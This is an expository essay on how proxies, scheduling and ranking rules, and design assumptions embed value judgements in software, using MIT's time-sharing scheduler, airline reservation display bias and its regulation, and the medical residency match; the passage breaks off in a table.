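# How Proxies, Ranking Rules and Design Assumptions Build Value Judgements into Software

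## What proxies, ranking rules and bias mean in software

Much software ranks people, or things that people want. A reservation system lists one flight above another, a hospital program scores patients by risk, and a social media feed shows some posts first and others hardly at all. The builders of such a system have to decide what to measure. Often they cannot measure the true goal, such as health or a satisfied reader, so they use a proxy, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal, such as money spent on treatment or the number of clicks. They also need a ranking rule, the procedure that determines who or what comes first in a list, a queue or a match. Finally, they have to make assumptions about the user, because a screen or a form only works for someone who can read it, reach it and fit their details into its boxes.

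Proxies, ranking rules and design assumptions are mostly engineering decisions, but they also affect who gets a seat, a treatment or an hour of computer time. A design team can settle who gets these things for years without anyone having argued for the outcome. The best-known warning about proxies, Goodhart's law, comes from economics. The usual vocabulary for the rest comes from the 1996 paper "Bias in Computer Systems".

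### From Goodhart's remark to Strathern's slogan

Charles Goodhart was an adviser at the Bank of England when he wrote *Problems of monetary management: the UK experience*, which the Reserve Bank of Australia published in 1975. In the sentence that made him famous outside his field, quoted in Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart*, he said that an observed statistical regularity tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He had in mind the links between the amount of money in the economy and incomes and inflation. Suppose a central bank notices that one measure of money has moved with inflation for years, and sets a target for that measure. Bankers who know their superiors are watching the figure put extra effort into it, or interpret their work a little differently to meet the target, and soon the figure is no longer a good guide to inflation.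 Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* gives roughly this explanation of the remark, which Goodhart made in Sydney. In an interview for Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart called it "a throwaway line in a speech".

A measure can stop tracking its target even when nobody cheats. A teaching dialogue from Lancaster University imagines policy-makers who restrict the sale of rings to slow population growth. Ring sales may well have tracked births until then, but couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying. Restricting sales would do nothing to slow growth because ring sales never caused births.

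*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) is one of several recent attempts to work out mathematically when Goodhart's law holds. It traces the law's later history through Keith Hoskin's 1996 reformulation to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it in 1997. Strathern was writing about the auditing of British universities, and most people now quote her wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart was talking about a correlation that an authority tries to exploit, while Strathern's much wider claim covers any measure in any institution. Her version also doesn't specify how much pressure it takes to spoil a measure, or how fast this happens.

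The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he argued that the more officials rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more open it is to corruption and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. The claim about distorting the activity goes beyond Goodhart's sentence. Police under political pressure who record serious crimes as minor ones make the statistics worse, but teachers who drill pupils for the test also make the teaching worse. The teaching example is a proxy failure, meaning that raising the proxy harms the true goal, which is much more serious than a measure merely becoming unreliable.

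### What makes a system biased

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman, then a computer scientist at Colby College, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum reserve the word "bias" for systems that systematically and unfairly discriminate against some people or groups in favour of others. In ordinary speech, the word can mean any slant. They define discrimination as unfair if it denies someone a good or an opportunity, or gives them a bad outcome, "on grounds that are unreasonable or inappropriate".

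Friedman and Nissenbaum use two examples to show why their definition of bias requires discrimination to be both systematic and unfair. In the first, a random glitch in a program that advises a lender corrupts one applicant's record and lowers her rating. She has suffered an injustice, but the program is unreliable rather than biased, because a recurrence would be no more likely to affect her or people like her than anyone else. The second example is the Patriot missile, which American forces used against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. A software error made its predictions less accurate the longer the system ran, and at least 28 Americans died in Dhahran as a result. The error was systematic, but Friedman and Nissenbaum leave it outside their analysis because it did not discriminate unfairly between people.

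The definition depends on what counts as "unreasonable or inappropriate". Most people would agree that a lender can reasonably refuse applicants who have a record of unpaid bills, but can't reasonably mark applicants down for foreign-sounding surnames. Both practices discriminate systematically, and the definition doesn't provide a way to distinguish them, so somebody has to judge which grounds are relevant to lending.

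The two authors studied 17 systems in fields that included banking, medicine, education and law, and sorted biases by where they come from. Preexisting bias comes from society, an institution or the system's designers. Their example is a loan program that marks down applicants from poor neighbourhoods because the bank already avoided such people. Technical bias comes from technical limits or from how a technical problem was solved. *Minimizing Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman, Brok and colleagues, 1996), a workshop report built on the same framework, gives the example of punch-card voting, where the card's layout and long written directions led less educated voters to spoil their ballots. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the users or their circumstances differ from those the designers assumed. For example, American learning software of the period often rewarded competitive, individual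 play, which put pupils from cultures that prize cooperation at a disadvantage.

Several of the workshop's examples involve the choice of whom to design for. One participant, Susan King Roth, had found that a mechanical voting machine displayed its text well above the eye level of short voters, many of them elderly women. Another example was the typewriter metaphor in word processors, which meant little in countries where people had never used typewriters. Presumably nobody wanted these results, but the designers had in mind a user who was fairly tall and familiar with typewriters.

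### Sharing one computer in the 1960s

Ranking rules are harder to judge, but Friedman and Nissenbaum describe a case simple enough to follow in full, the scheduling of a computer that many people used at once.

In the late 1950s the MIT Computation Center ran users' programs in batches. *The Priority Problem* (Greenberger, 1965) reports that by 1958 users waited several days for their results, and sometimes a week or more. Since new programs usually contain errors, programmers had to resubmit them and wait repeatedly. MIT could not give everyone a private machine, because the IBM 7094 it used a few years later cost about $3.5 million. Some people got ahead of the line. In *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)*, Walden and Van Vleck (2011) include the recollection that IBM, which supplied the computer on generous terms, could have its president's yacht-racing handicaps calculated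 on it, and that operators had orders to stop whatever was running when such a request came in.

In time-sharing, a supervisor program runs each user's program for a fraction of a second, called a quantum, and then moves to the next, so that everyone at a typewriter terminal seems to have the machine to themselves. The simplest version, round robin, goes around the users in turn. Corbató, Daggett and Daley (1962), in *An Experimental Time-Sharing System*, pointed out that round robin collapses under load because the computer ends up spending its time moving programs in and out of its small memory. They wanted service to decline gradually instead, and specified that it should decline for the "large and long-running users". Corbató devised the multilevel scheduler, which does this with a series of queues.

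A program's size determines its entry level, which is [log₂([w_p / w_q] + 1)], where w_p is the number of words in the program, w_q is the number of words the machine can move in and out of memory in one quantum, and the square brackets mean "round down". Small programs therefore start at level 0. The supervisor takes the program at the head of the lowest-numbered occupied level, ℓ, and runs it for up to 2^ℓ quanta, so a program gets one quantum at level 0, two at level 1 and four at level 2. If the program has not replied to its user by then, it moves to the back of the queue at level ℓ + 1, which has lower priority. A program that arrives at a lower-numbered level interrupts any program running at a higher-numbered one. The supervisor does not need advance information about which jobs are long, since "long runs must in effect prove they are long".

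In an invented example, one long job needing six quanta arrives at time 0, and six short jobs needing one quantum each arrive at times 1 to 6. All the programs are small, and moving them in and out of memory takes no time.

| Job (invented) | Arrives | Quanta needed | Finishes, first come first served | Total time | Finishes, multilevel | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
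| Short A | 1 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Short B | 2 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Short C | 3 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Short D | 4 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Short E | 5 | 1 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Short F | 6 | 1 | 12 | 6 | 7 | 1 |

Under the multilevel rule, the long job runs for one quantum without finishing and drops to level 1. The short jobs then occupy the processor until time 7. The long job then gets two quanta at level 1, drops to level 2 and finishes at time 12. The average time falls from 6 quanta to about 2.6. Six of the seven users are far better off, and the seventh waits twice as long. If short jobs kept arriving at one per quantum, the long job would never run again.

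Corbató and his co-authors noted that with too many active users at the lower-numbered levels, programs at some higher level may get no service at all. In their estimates for MIT's machine, they adopted what they called an arbitrary criterion, that even the largest program should always get some service. On the equipment of 1962, this limited the system to about four users. Later versions, on better hardware, served about 30.

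### How users got around it

Friedman and Nissenbaum report, from correspondence with Corbató, that some users with long jobs got back to the front of the queue by stopping the program by hand and restarting it a moment later from where it had left off. The scheduler then treated it as new work, so a long computation could run as a string of short ones, each with top priority. The system's manual, *The Compatible Time-Sharing System* (Corbató, Daggett and colleagues, 1963), shows why this was possible. A user could send a "quit signal" from the terminal at any time, which left the program "dormant" with its memory intact, and a newly typed command took immediate priority over whatever was running.

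Suppose that short jobs keep arriving every quantum in the invented timetable, but the owner of the long job stops and restarts it after each quantum, so that it rejoins the top queue behind the latest arrival. The long job, which would otherwise never have finished, now finishes at time 21. The short jobs, which each took one quantum before, eventually take six.

By 1968 such tricks were familiar enough for Coffman and Kleinrock to survey them in *Computer scheduling methods and their countermeasures*, which described how a user might beat each of the scheduling rules then in use. Users could beat most of the rules by splitting a long job into many short ones, or by sending pointless messages to their own terminals to make a long calculation look interactive. "Again, the clever user wins", they remarked of one rule, and the losers included people with equally long jobs who did not know the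 trick or would not use it.

This is an example of Goodhart's law from more than a decade before the law was named. The designers wanted to give quick answers to people sitting at typewriters. The supervisor could not observe that directly, so they used a proxy, the computing time a program had consumed since it last replied. Once programs with low figures got priority, people with long jobs found ways to produce low figures.

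### Is first come, first served the fair baseline?

Friedman and Nissenbaum count the scheduler as biased because they think the disadvantage it creates is both systematic and unfair. They argue that it is systematic because anyone who regularly runs long programs regularly ends up with the lowest priority. To argue that it is unfair, they compare the scheduler to everyday queues. At a bank or a cinema, people generally think it fairest to serve whoever came first. They liken the scheduler to a shop in which anybody with fewer than ten items could push in ahead of anybody with more. Shoppers would object to that, although they accept an express checkout.

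Greenberger, writing at MIT while the scheduler was in service, observed that arrival order is a priority rule like any other, and that it favours those who have waited longest. He compared it with other rules on four jobs needing 4, 2, 3 and 1 quanta. Served in that order, they finish at times 4, 6, 9 and 10, a total of 29. Serving the shortest first cuts the total to 20, but the longest job then finishes at 10 instead of 4. The contrary intuition, that arrival order is neutral, is old. *Queues in Law* (Perry and Zarsky, 2013) cites an American statute of 1860 under which telegraph messages were to be "impartially transmitted in the order of their reception", with an exception for the government's own.

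Arrival order needs a justification if it is to be the standard by which other rules count as unfair. John and Millum (2020) argue in *First Come, First Served?* that waiting time has no moral weight of its own, and they also use a supermarket example. People get angry when a shopper with two items cuts in front of a full trolley, but not when the same shopper uses an express checkout. In both cases someone who arrived later leaves earlier, for the same reason of efficiency. According to John and Millum, people object to the first case because the shopper breaks a rule that everyone else is keeping. People in a reasonably just queue have a right that others not cut in, which is different from a right to be served in order of arrival.

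If that is correct, Friedman and Nissenbaum's comparison does not fully support their argument. The multilevel rule was the system's published rule and applied to every program, so it seems more like an express checkout than queue-jumping. The people who stopped and restarted their jobs most resemble queue-jumpers, though how badly they behaved depends on whether the rule they were evading was fair. John and Millum do think first come, first served is often justified, mainly where the candidates are in relevantly similar circumstances, since it then works much like a lottery with equal chances. But someone who wants a line of text corrected and someone who wants an hour of calculation are not in similar circumstances. Even where claims are roughly equal, the rule has critics. Haustein and Jox (2024), in *Allocation of Treatment Slots in Elective Mental Health Care*, question it for a psychiatric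 day hospital and propose "last come, first served". Filleul and Racine (2025), in *Envisioning a Living Ethics Approach to the Allocation of Scarce Resources*, find that proposal original but too much the product of expert deduction.

Favouring short jobs still depends on assumptions about the cost of waiting, as Greenberger's analysis shows. Let c be the cost of keeping a user waiting for one more minute and t the time the job needs. If c stays constant over time, the total cost is lowest when the computer serves the job with the highest c/t first. Shortest-first follows only if c is also the same for everyone. A ten-minute job should go ahead of a one-minute job if delaying it costs more than ten times as much per minute, but the scheduler had no information about these costs. Greenberger also doubted that c is constant over time, since a second minute of waiting may well be worse than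 the first. He asked whether better service should go to a researcher working intensively through a series of lengthy statistical regressions or to a casual user making a small edit every fifteen minutes. He did not think the shortness of a job could settle the question.

I think users with long jobs can still object that serving short jobs first puts no limit on their wait, and that the same people keep having to wait. A shopper with a full trolley today may have two items tomorrow, but a physicist whose work consists of long calculations is at the back every day and, on a busy system, might not be served at all. One can object to this without believing that jobs must always run in the order they arrive.

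Friedman and Nissenbaum's label for the bias, "technical", is also open to question. They use it because they think nobody was prejudiced against long jobs beforehand and the rule arose from an attempt to share a scarce processor. Yet Greenberger records that MIT's batch service had already given short jobs express treatment at certain hours and put very long ones off to the night shift. Corbató and his colleagues defined time-sharing by its concern for "the efficiency of persons trying to use a computer". "Technical" suits the decision to send large programs to a higher-numbered level, which was a response to slow disks, but it fits less well with favouring quick exchanges at the keyboard, since that was the system's purpose.

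Later designers gave long jobs firmer protection. Coffman and Kleinrock report that users at the University of California at Santa Barbara declared their work interactive or batch. Interactive jobs could take only the first half of each stretch of time, so a lone batch user among many interactive ones did better by declaring the work honestly. Multics, the successor to MIT's system, at first inherited the multilevel queues. Mullen (2016) recounts in *The Multics Scheduler* that in 1975 Multics acquired a scheduler that let an administrator promise each group of users a percentage of the machine. The universities of Bristol and Bath bought a computer together because of that promise, since Bath was the poorer partner and needed to know it would get its share. Mullen had to make one exception to the percentages to keep response times tolerable. Anyone who had just typed something still got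 a short first turn ahead of the groups' queues, in order of arrival.

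## Airline reservation screens: which flight is listed first

In the airline reservation systems of the 1980s, the company that wrote the ranking rule usually had its own flights on the list, whereas the people who wrote MIT's scheduler did not compete with the users whose jobs it ranked. American Airlines owned Sabre, the largest system in the United States, and United Airlines owned Apollo, the next largest. Both systems also listed rival airlines' flights, and until 1984 no regulation stopped an owner from putting its own flights at the top.

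### What the travel agent saw

Several large airlines began placing terminals in travel agents' offices in the mid-1970s. An agent typed in two cities, a date and a rough departure time. The system picked flights from its database, put them in order and showed the first screen of results. The agent could then book a seat and print the ticket, or press a key for the next screen. The airlines listed their rivals' flights too, because no airline flew everywhere and few agents had a second system to consult, so a terminal that showed only its owner's flights would have been of little use to them.

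By 1985, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), 43 percent of American travel agencies, measured by revenue, used Sabre and 27 percent used Apollo. Airlines sold 57 percent of their tickets, by revenue, through such systems. Almost every airline needed to be listed, and an airline that owned a system generally charged its closer competitors more for a listing.

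Each screen could show only a few flights. The court said it had room for eight, while the US Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) put the space at about seven lines. Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996) give two to five options per screen, perhaps because a journey with a change of planes needs more than one line. They also report that travel agents made 90 percent of their bookings from the first screen.

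The 90 percent figure doesn't show how much the order itself mattered. A good system puts the most convenient flight first, so agents would book mostly from the first screen even if position had no influence on them. The US Department of Transportation accepted this but added that a flight also gets more bookings simply because it is listed higher, as the airlines that owned the systems had long known.

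A more informative measure is the extra revenue an airline earned from agencies that used its system. *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, describes a 1983 analysis for United, which found that equipping an agency with Apollo instead of a rival's system raised United's revenue by 13 percent. United later cut this figure by about half, objecting that it combined extra sales with sales United had only avoided losing to another owner's system. GAO agreed that system owners earned extra revenue, but thought the evidence too weak to say how much.

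American's president, Robert Crandall, testified to Congress that preferential display of the airline's flights, and the market share it brought, was "the competitive raison d'etre" for creating Sabre (quoted in Sandvig 2014, *Auditing Algorithms*).

### A penalty of thirty minutes

The court used a hypothetical case to explain one way a system can favour its owner. Frontier has a nonstop flight from Denver to New York at noon, and United has an identical flight at 12:25. A customer asks for a flight around noon, and the travel agent uses United's system. That system adds a 30-minute penalty to every competitor's flight.

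| Flight in the court's example | Departs | Minutes from noon | Penalty | Minutes used for ranking | Place on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United | 12:25 | 25 | 0 | 25 | First |
| Frontier | 12:00 | 0 | 30 | 30 | Second |

The computer penalizes Frontier's flight by ranking it as if it left at 12:30, which puts United's flight ahead by five minutes. If United's flight had left at 12:35, Frontier's would have ranked higher despite the penalty.

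The screen still showed the true departure times, so the court thought a moderately alert agent would not mistake United's flight for the more convenient one. But many customers don't much care whether they leave at 12:00 or 12:25, and an agent serving one of them has no reason to look past the top line. On a busy route, several small adjustments like this could also push a rival's flight onto the second screen, where the agent might never see it. The court said the advantage seemed small but was apparently worth millions of dollars in extra revenue.

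### The rule of 1984 and the ways around it

Travel agents and airlines without their own reservation systems complained to Congress, which had the Civil Aeronautics Board and the Justice Department investigate in 1982. In July 1984 the Board, which regulated airlines until it closed at the end of that year, prohibited system owners from using an airline's identity to select or rank flights and from charging different airlines different fees for the same service. United argued in court that the Board had no power to make general rules and could only act against particular airlines after a hearing. The court upheld the rules and held that the Board could prohibit practices likely to deceive customers without proving that anyone had been deceived.

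In response to the ban on unequal fees, United and American each set a single fee that left many airlines paying far more than before. Republic Airlines challenged the ban in court for that reason.

The ban on ranking flights by airline applied only to a system's main display, so some owners built additional displays that favoured their own flights and encouraged their use. The Department of Transportation, which took over from the Board, persuaded them to stop and, in 1992, formally banned such displays.

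GAO's *Computer Reservation Systems* (1992) describes the crude kind of bias as virtually eliminated, but also cites the US Department of Transportation's finding that airlines that owned a system still earned at least 9 percent more than they would have without one. The Department (1988) had called the additional revenue from an owner's ties with its subscribing agents the "halo effect". No study had established its cause, but the Department suspected parts of the systems' design other than the ranking rule. An agent could sometimes get information about the owner's flights with fewer keystrokes, and got an instant seat assignment on the owner's airline but might wait minutes or hours for one on another. Revenue figures after 1984 are therefore poor evidence about ranking, since an agency could favour the owner for several reasons.

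### Criteria that named no airline

An owner could still lawfully improve its position by choosing a facially neutral criterion, a ranking factor that names no party but favours one. Airlines differ in their networks and timetables, so almost any description of a desirable journey fits some of them better than others. American had asked the Department to reduce other systems' use of total travel time in ranking, and its internal documents showed it knew that this factor tended to give its flights a worse position.

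Two criteria caused most of the trouble in the 1990s. One was a preference for "on-line" connections, in which the passenger changes planes but stays with the same airline, over "interline" connections, in which the passenger also changes airlines. The other was closeness to the requested departure time. Both suited airlines that ran hubs, such as American and United. A hub airline brings passengers from many cities to one airport at about the same time and sends them on aboard its other flights, so nearly every connection it wants to sell is on-line. A smaller airline that flies into another airline's hub depends much more on passengers who arrive or leave with a different airline.

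Frontier Airlines, a new company with the same name as the airline in the court's example, complained about the on-line preference at Denver, United's hub. On some routes, Frontier's jets competed with slower turboprops that a commuter airline flew under United's flight code, an arrangement called code-sharing. Apollo treated a connection between United and the commuter airline as on-line because both flights carried United's code, but it treated a connection between United and Frontier as interline, even though passengers changed planes and operating companies in both cases. Frontier's connections appeared so far down the list that many agents allegedly never learned of them.

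Before 1984, United announced that code-sharing, the listing of two airlines' flights under one code, was deceptive and that it would remove such connections from its system. The Board ordered United to keep them. A decade later, code-sharing moved United's partner above Frontier on United's screens.

Another newcomer, Reno Air, gave an example of a ranking that is hard to defend. When an agent searched Apollo for a journey from Newark to Reno after 12:30 p.m., the screen listed 17 on-line connections before a connection between an American flight and a Reno Air flight. The eighteenth connection arrived earlier than all of them, and more than four hours earlier than nine of them.

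Apollo ranked services largely by how close they were to the requested time, a measure the industry called displacement time. It did not use total travel time, or "elapsed time", in choosing which services to display. Ranking by displacement time harmed airlines with direct services, such as Alaska Airlines and Midwest Express. Both ran many "single-plane" flights, which may land on the way but don't require passengers to change aircraft. These were usually quicker than connections, with less risk of a missed flight or lost luggage.

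An invented timetable shows how this works. A traveller asks to leave at 9:00, and both cities are in the same time zone.

| Service (invented) | Departs | Arrives | Displacement time | Elapsed time | Rank by displacement | Rank by elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection A | 9:00 | 14:00 | 0 min | 5 h 00 | 1 | 5 |
| Connection B | 8:50 | 13:40 | 10 min | 4 h 50 | 2 | 4 |
| Connection C | 9:20 | 13:50 | 20 min | 4 h 30 | 3 | 2 |
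| Connection D | 9:30 | 14:15 | 30 min | 4 h 45 | 4 | 3 |
| Single-plane flight | 9:45 | 12:45 | 45 min | 3 h 00 | 5 | 1 |

The single-plane flight leaves 45 minutes later than requested and arrives almost an hour before anything else. If each connection takes two lines, the four connections fill a seven-line screen, and the single-plane flight appears on the next screen even though it is the best service. Airlines with hubs benefit because they can combine their flights into many connections, one of which will usually leave close to the requested time, while an airline with two direct flights a day has only two chances to match it.

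Apollo's ranking could also favor an airline that did not own a share of the system, if the airline's network suited the ranking rules. Between Orange County, California, and Seattle, Apollo listed a service from America West, which was not an owner, above other airlines' single-plane flights, even though it took passengers east to Phoenix before they turned north.

Alaska estimated that Apollo's display could cost it $15 million a year in revenue, and Midwest Express put its own loss at several million. Both airlines had an interest in high figures, and the Department said the estimates suggested substantial damage "if accurate". The Department also had support from the American Society of Travel Agents, which had less at stake. The society protested that its members should not have to go through five screens to find a one-stop flight that was quicker than the connections listed above it.

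### What the owners said, and the reply

Supporters of the on-line preference could point out that travellers generally like to stay with one airline, and the Department agreed that they do. Even Alaska Airlines had supported the preference when the Department reviewed its rules at the start of the decade. But an airline that runs both flights of a connection usually times the second to leave soon after the first arrives, so on-line connections tend to rank well on elapsed time without a preference. Adding one makes a difference mainly when the on-line connection is slower or otherwise less convenient.

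The reply is strong against a rule that puts every on-line connection above every interline one, but weaker against a rule that gives on-line connections a modest allowance. Some travellers would gladly spend an extra half hour to deal with a single company if something goes wrong, and ranking by elapsed time does not reflect that preference. The Department praised single-plane flights partly because they spare passengers lost bags and missed connections. Still, no plausible allowance of this kind would justify the Newark–Reno display, where some of the favoured connections arrived more than four hours later.

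United defended displacement time by arguing that people choose flights by departure time. Galileo, the company that ran Apollo, added that if single-plane flights always came first, agents would have to scroll past flights at useless times before they saw any connections. The Department thought elapsed time usually mattered more to travellers. It also noted that few routes had many single-plane flights, and that Galileo had produced no evidence that agents complained when an earlier display listed all single-plane flights first.

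United rightly pointed out that some connections were quicker than some single-plane flights. The Department responded by letting systems either rank single-plane flights above connections or make elapsed time a significant factor in selecting which flights to show.

Elapsed time is also a proxy for a convenient journey. When systems used it to rank nonstop flights, some airlines had already submitted unrealistically short flight times to be listed higher. The systems' operators had agreed to stop ranking nonstops that way. The Department thought the new rule was compatible with that agreement because it was concerned with single-plane flights listed below slower connections.

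The owners' broadest argument was that no regulation was needed, because systems competed for travel agents and an agent who disliked a display could change systems. The Department partly accepted this argument in its 1992 rules. At that time every system offered at least one display without an on-line preference, and none of Sabre's displays had one. By 1997 all of Sabre's displays for journeys within North America had the preference. Apollo had kept its ranking for three years after the Department first questioned it, despite repeated protests from the travel agents' association. Opponents of regulation could not name a case in which agents' wishes had changed a ranking rule, although agents' demand did explain why systems offered more than one display.

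Competition could work as the owners described only if agents noticed that a better flight was missing from the screen, cared about it and were able to leave the system. Agents were pressed for time, and contracts described in the GAO report required an agency that left early to pay 80 percent of the fees for the rest of the term. Apollo's sales company replied that a better display was only a few keystrokes away, but that made little difference if busy agents didn't use it. An agent who was satisfied with the system could still give bad advice, and the traveller could not object because they never saw the screen.

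The November 1997 rules were mild. Each system had to offer at least one display that treated on-line and interline connections alike and was as useful as its other displays, but this display did not have to appear first. Sabre estimated that adding it would cost $120,000. The elapsed-time rule, which gave the systems a choice, applied to all integrated displays. A third proposal would have required every ranking criterion to be "rationally related to consumer preferences", but the Department put it off after Sabre, several airlines and even Midwest Express called it too vague. The objection is understandable, since travellers want different things and the Department had said for years that it doubted there was a single best way to order flights. Without such a rule, though, the Department could prohibit a bad criterion only after somebody had found it and complained.

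### Which airlines the designers had in mind

Friedman and Nissenbaum use the preference for on-line connections to show how a rule can become unfair when circumstances change. They imagine a reservation system built for airlines that all fly national routes, where they say the preference causes no systematic unfairness. When the owners later admit international airlines, the same rule puts the newcomers at a disadvantage, which is a case of emergent bias.

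They describe a traveller who flies from Phoenix to London and changes planes in New York. If the first flight is with American Airlines, the system ranks American's flight from New York to London above British Airways' flight, although the traveller has to change planes either way. British Airways can't solve this by adding a flight from Phoenix to New York, because US law keeps foreign airlines off domestic routes. So even a well-run foreign airline couldn't build a hub there, though a small domestic airline could in principle.

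The scenario is useful because it separates the effect of a rule from the motives of the people who wrote it. But its starting assumption, that the preference treats domestic airlines evenly, seems too generous. That is true only if the airlines have similar networks, and Frontier's complaint came from a purely domestic market. A designer who assumed that every airline was large and could carry a passenger all the way would have overlooked Frontier as well as British Airways.

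Regulators also thought mainly of domestic airlines. The Board's 1984 ban on bias had an exemption that let owners keep biasing their displays against certain foreign airlines, and British Airways challenged part of it in court. A newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's online archive, describes how American had settled a dispute by July 1988 on terms similar to principles that a European aviation conference had just agreed for reservation systems. According to the report, American and United were likely to make similar deals with other European airlines.

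The Department regulated these systems on the assumption that airlines controlled them and would use them against other airlines. This assumption fitted Sabre and Apollo well, but the rules would lose their main justification if the airlines sold the systems.

### Deregulation in 2004

By the end of 2003, all the American airlines that had controlled a reservation system had sold it. The last to sell were the three owners of Worldspan. Airlines were also selling more tickets on their own websites, and could bargain for lower fees by withholding their cheapest fares from the systems. The US Department of Transportation's *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004) therefore let most of the rules expire on 31 January 2004. The ban on display bias lasted until 31 July to give the industry time to prepare.

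The Department kept the ban for those six months because it expected that systems might otherwise bias their displays at once. It also foresaw a new form of the problem, the "sale of bias", in which an independent system with no flights of its own to favour takes money from an airline for a better position. To limit bias, the Department relied on its general power to act against unfair or deceptive practices and on the spread of other ways to buy a ticket.

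For a while, private contracts restricted display bias much as regulation had. Cranky Flier's *American Sues Sabre to Stop Being Biased and Sloppy* (2021) reports that larger airlines' agreements with Sabre prohibited bias. American had built Sabre, and its president had once defended preferential display before Congress, but in 2021 it sued Sabre under such a clause. The agreement, dating from 1998, required Sabre to show American's flights "fairly, neutrally, and accurately".

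The dispute now went beyond the order of flights. Sabre had introduced a display that compared bundles of fares and services, and according to Skift (2021), American alleged that the display gave agents the false impression that Delta sold products American lacked. A contract of this kind can protect a large airline with the bargaining power to demand it, but a small airline may have no such clause, and the traveller is not a party to the contract.

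### What governs travel sites now

The United States has had a display rule again since 2016. As of July 2026, *Electronic Airline Information Systems* (2016), in eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, covers any system that combines several airlines' schedules, fares or available seats for sale in the United States. It applies to the successors of Sabre and Apollo, now called global distribution systems, and also to corporate booking tools and flight search sites.

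The rule now allows a site to rank flights by airline identity, but the site must state at the top of every page of results that the flights are not in neutral order and that certain airlines get preferential treatment. The 30-minute penalty in the court's example would be lawful today with such a notice, provided the site also ranked the best match for the customer's chosen criteria first. The ranking requirement matters more in practice, because someone who sorts by lowest fare must see the lowest fare at the top or displayed more prominently than the rest.

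The rule is looser about default settings. A system may choose its own "default display parameters" as long as they are not deceptive, and there is no equivalent of the 1997 requirement on elapsed time. A site could probably rank flights by closeness to the requested departure time if it made clear that it was doing so. An automatic preference for on-line connections, which stay with one airline, is a harder case. A site must disclose factors "directly or indirectly relating to carrier identity", and one could argue that this preference is such a factor, but the text does not settle the question.

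In January 2026, Bloomberg Government's *US Aims to Ease Enforcement of Airline Consumer Protection Rules* reported that the Department of Transportation had proposed to warn airlines and ticket agents before seeking penalties. A biased default could affect many searches before the first warning, especially if nobody outside the company knows how the ranking works.

The European Union, by contrast, has had a code of conduct for reservation systems continuously since 1989. The code, revised in 2009, covers systems that serve travel agents. An official evaluation in 2020 found that neutral display still mattered because agents relied heavily on these systems, particularly for business travel. But it questioned whether special treatment of the traditional systems was still justified now that airlines had sold them and customers had moved online.

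The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in May, would replace the code and extend neutral display to consumer sites that sell or link to tickets for travel by air, rail, road and water. Small and medium-sized companies and general search engines would be exempt. Sites could not rank by anything "directly or indirectly related to the transport operator's identity" unless the user asked for it. A consumer site could accept payment for prominence, but it would have to label the results and could use the paid order only at the user's request. This is much stricter than the American rule, which requires only disclosure.

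The proposal also requires a site to choose its default order from a list of criteria that includes final price, travel time, departure time, greenhouse gas emissions and accessibility for disabled passengers. In effect, the Commission is attempting what the American regulator put off in 1997, by naming acceptable criteria instead of asking whether each one is rationally related to what travellers want. The list does not rank the criteria, so a site that puts the cheapest journey first and one that puts the lowest emissions first would both comply, though they would favour different companies. For connecting services, the list pairs departure time with total travel time, which would make an ordering like Apollo's harder to justify.

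A site should normally show each service only once, but two airlines that share a code could each ask to have the same flight listed as their own. Another provision applies to the international airlines that Friedman and Nissenbaum discuss. It allows the Commission to require systems for travel agents to treat a foreign country's airlines as that country treats European ones.

The proposed booking rules are not yet law, and the 2009 code remains in force until a replacement passes. In November 2026 the Maltese newspaper Illum named the member who would lead the European Parliament's negotiations on the proposal. Independent rail companies have already objected to the neutral display duties. Their association, ALLRAIL, argues in *Making the EU Passenger Package Work* (2026) that the duties would restrict independent ticket sellers too heavily without addressing the conflict of interest when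 a transport company also owns a ticket seller. That conflict has largely disappeared from airline reservation systems, but European train operators often still run the main ticket site.

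## The medical residency match: whose preferences come first

New doctors in the United States have to train in a hospital as residents, usually for three to seven years, before they can practise independently. Most find a position through the Match, which the nonprofit National Resident Matching Program (NRMP) runs every year. Applicants interview at residency programs and rank the ones they would accept. The programs rank the applicants in the same way, and a computer uses the lists to assign applicants to programs. According to NRMP's *2026 Main Residency Match By the Numbers* (2026), 48,050 applicants submitted lists that year and hospitals offered 44,344 positions, both records.

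Unlike American and United, which competed with the airlines they listed, the NRMP does not employ residents itself. But it still needs a rule for when applicants and hospitals want different things, and until 1997 that rule mostly started from the hospitals' choices.

### Why the matching has to be stable

In the 1940s hospitals competed for students by hiring them earlier and earlier. By the middle of the decade they were typically signing contracts two years before the job began, as Roth and Peranson recount in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (1999). Hospitals also made "exploding" offers, which expired before students could compare them with others. The clearinghouse of the early 1950s ended both practices by having everyone choose at once.

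A clearinghouse only works if people abide by its results. A matching is stable if nobody is matched with a partner they left off their list, and if no applicant and program would both rather have each other than what they got. Such a pair could ignore the match and make their own arrangement. Some regions of Britain's National Health Service tried algorithms that produced unstable matchings, and most of those schemes failed.

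One way to reach a stable matching is to let the programs make offers. Each program offers its positions to the applicants at the top of its list. An applicant with several offers keeps the one they prefer most and rejects the others, and each rejected program makes an offer to the next applicant on its list. No acceptance is final until the offers stop. The procedure also works in reverse, with applicants applying to programs.

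### Two students and two programs

Which side starts can affect the outcome. Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996) reproduce a small example from Williams and colleagues (1981) in which each program has one position.

| | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | Program A | Program B |
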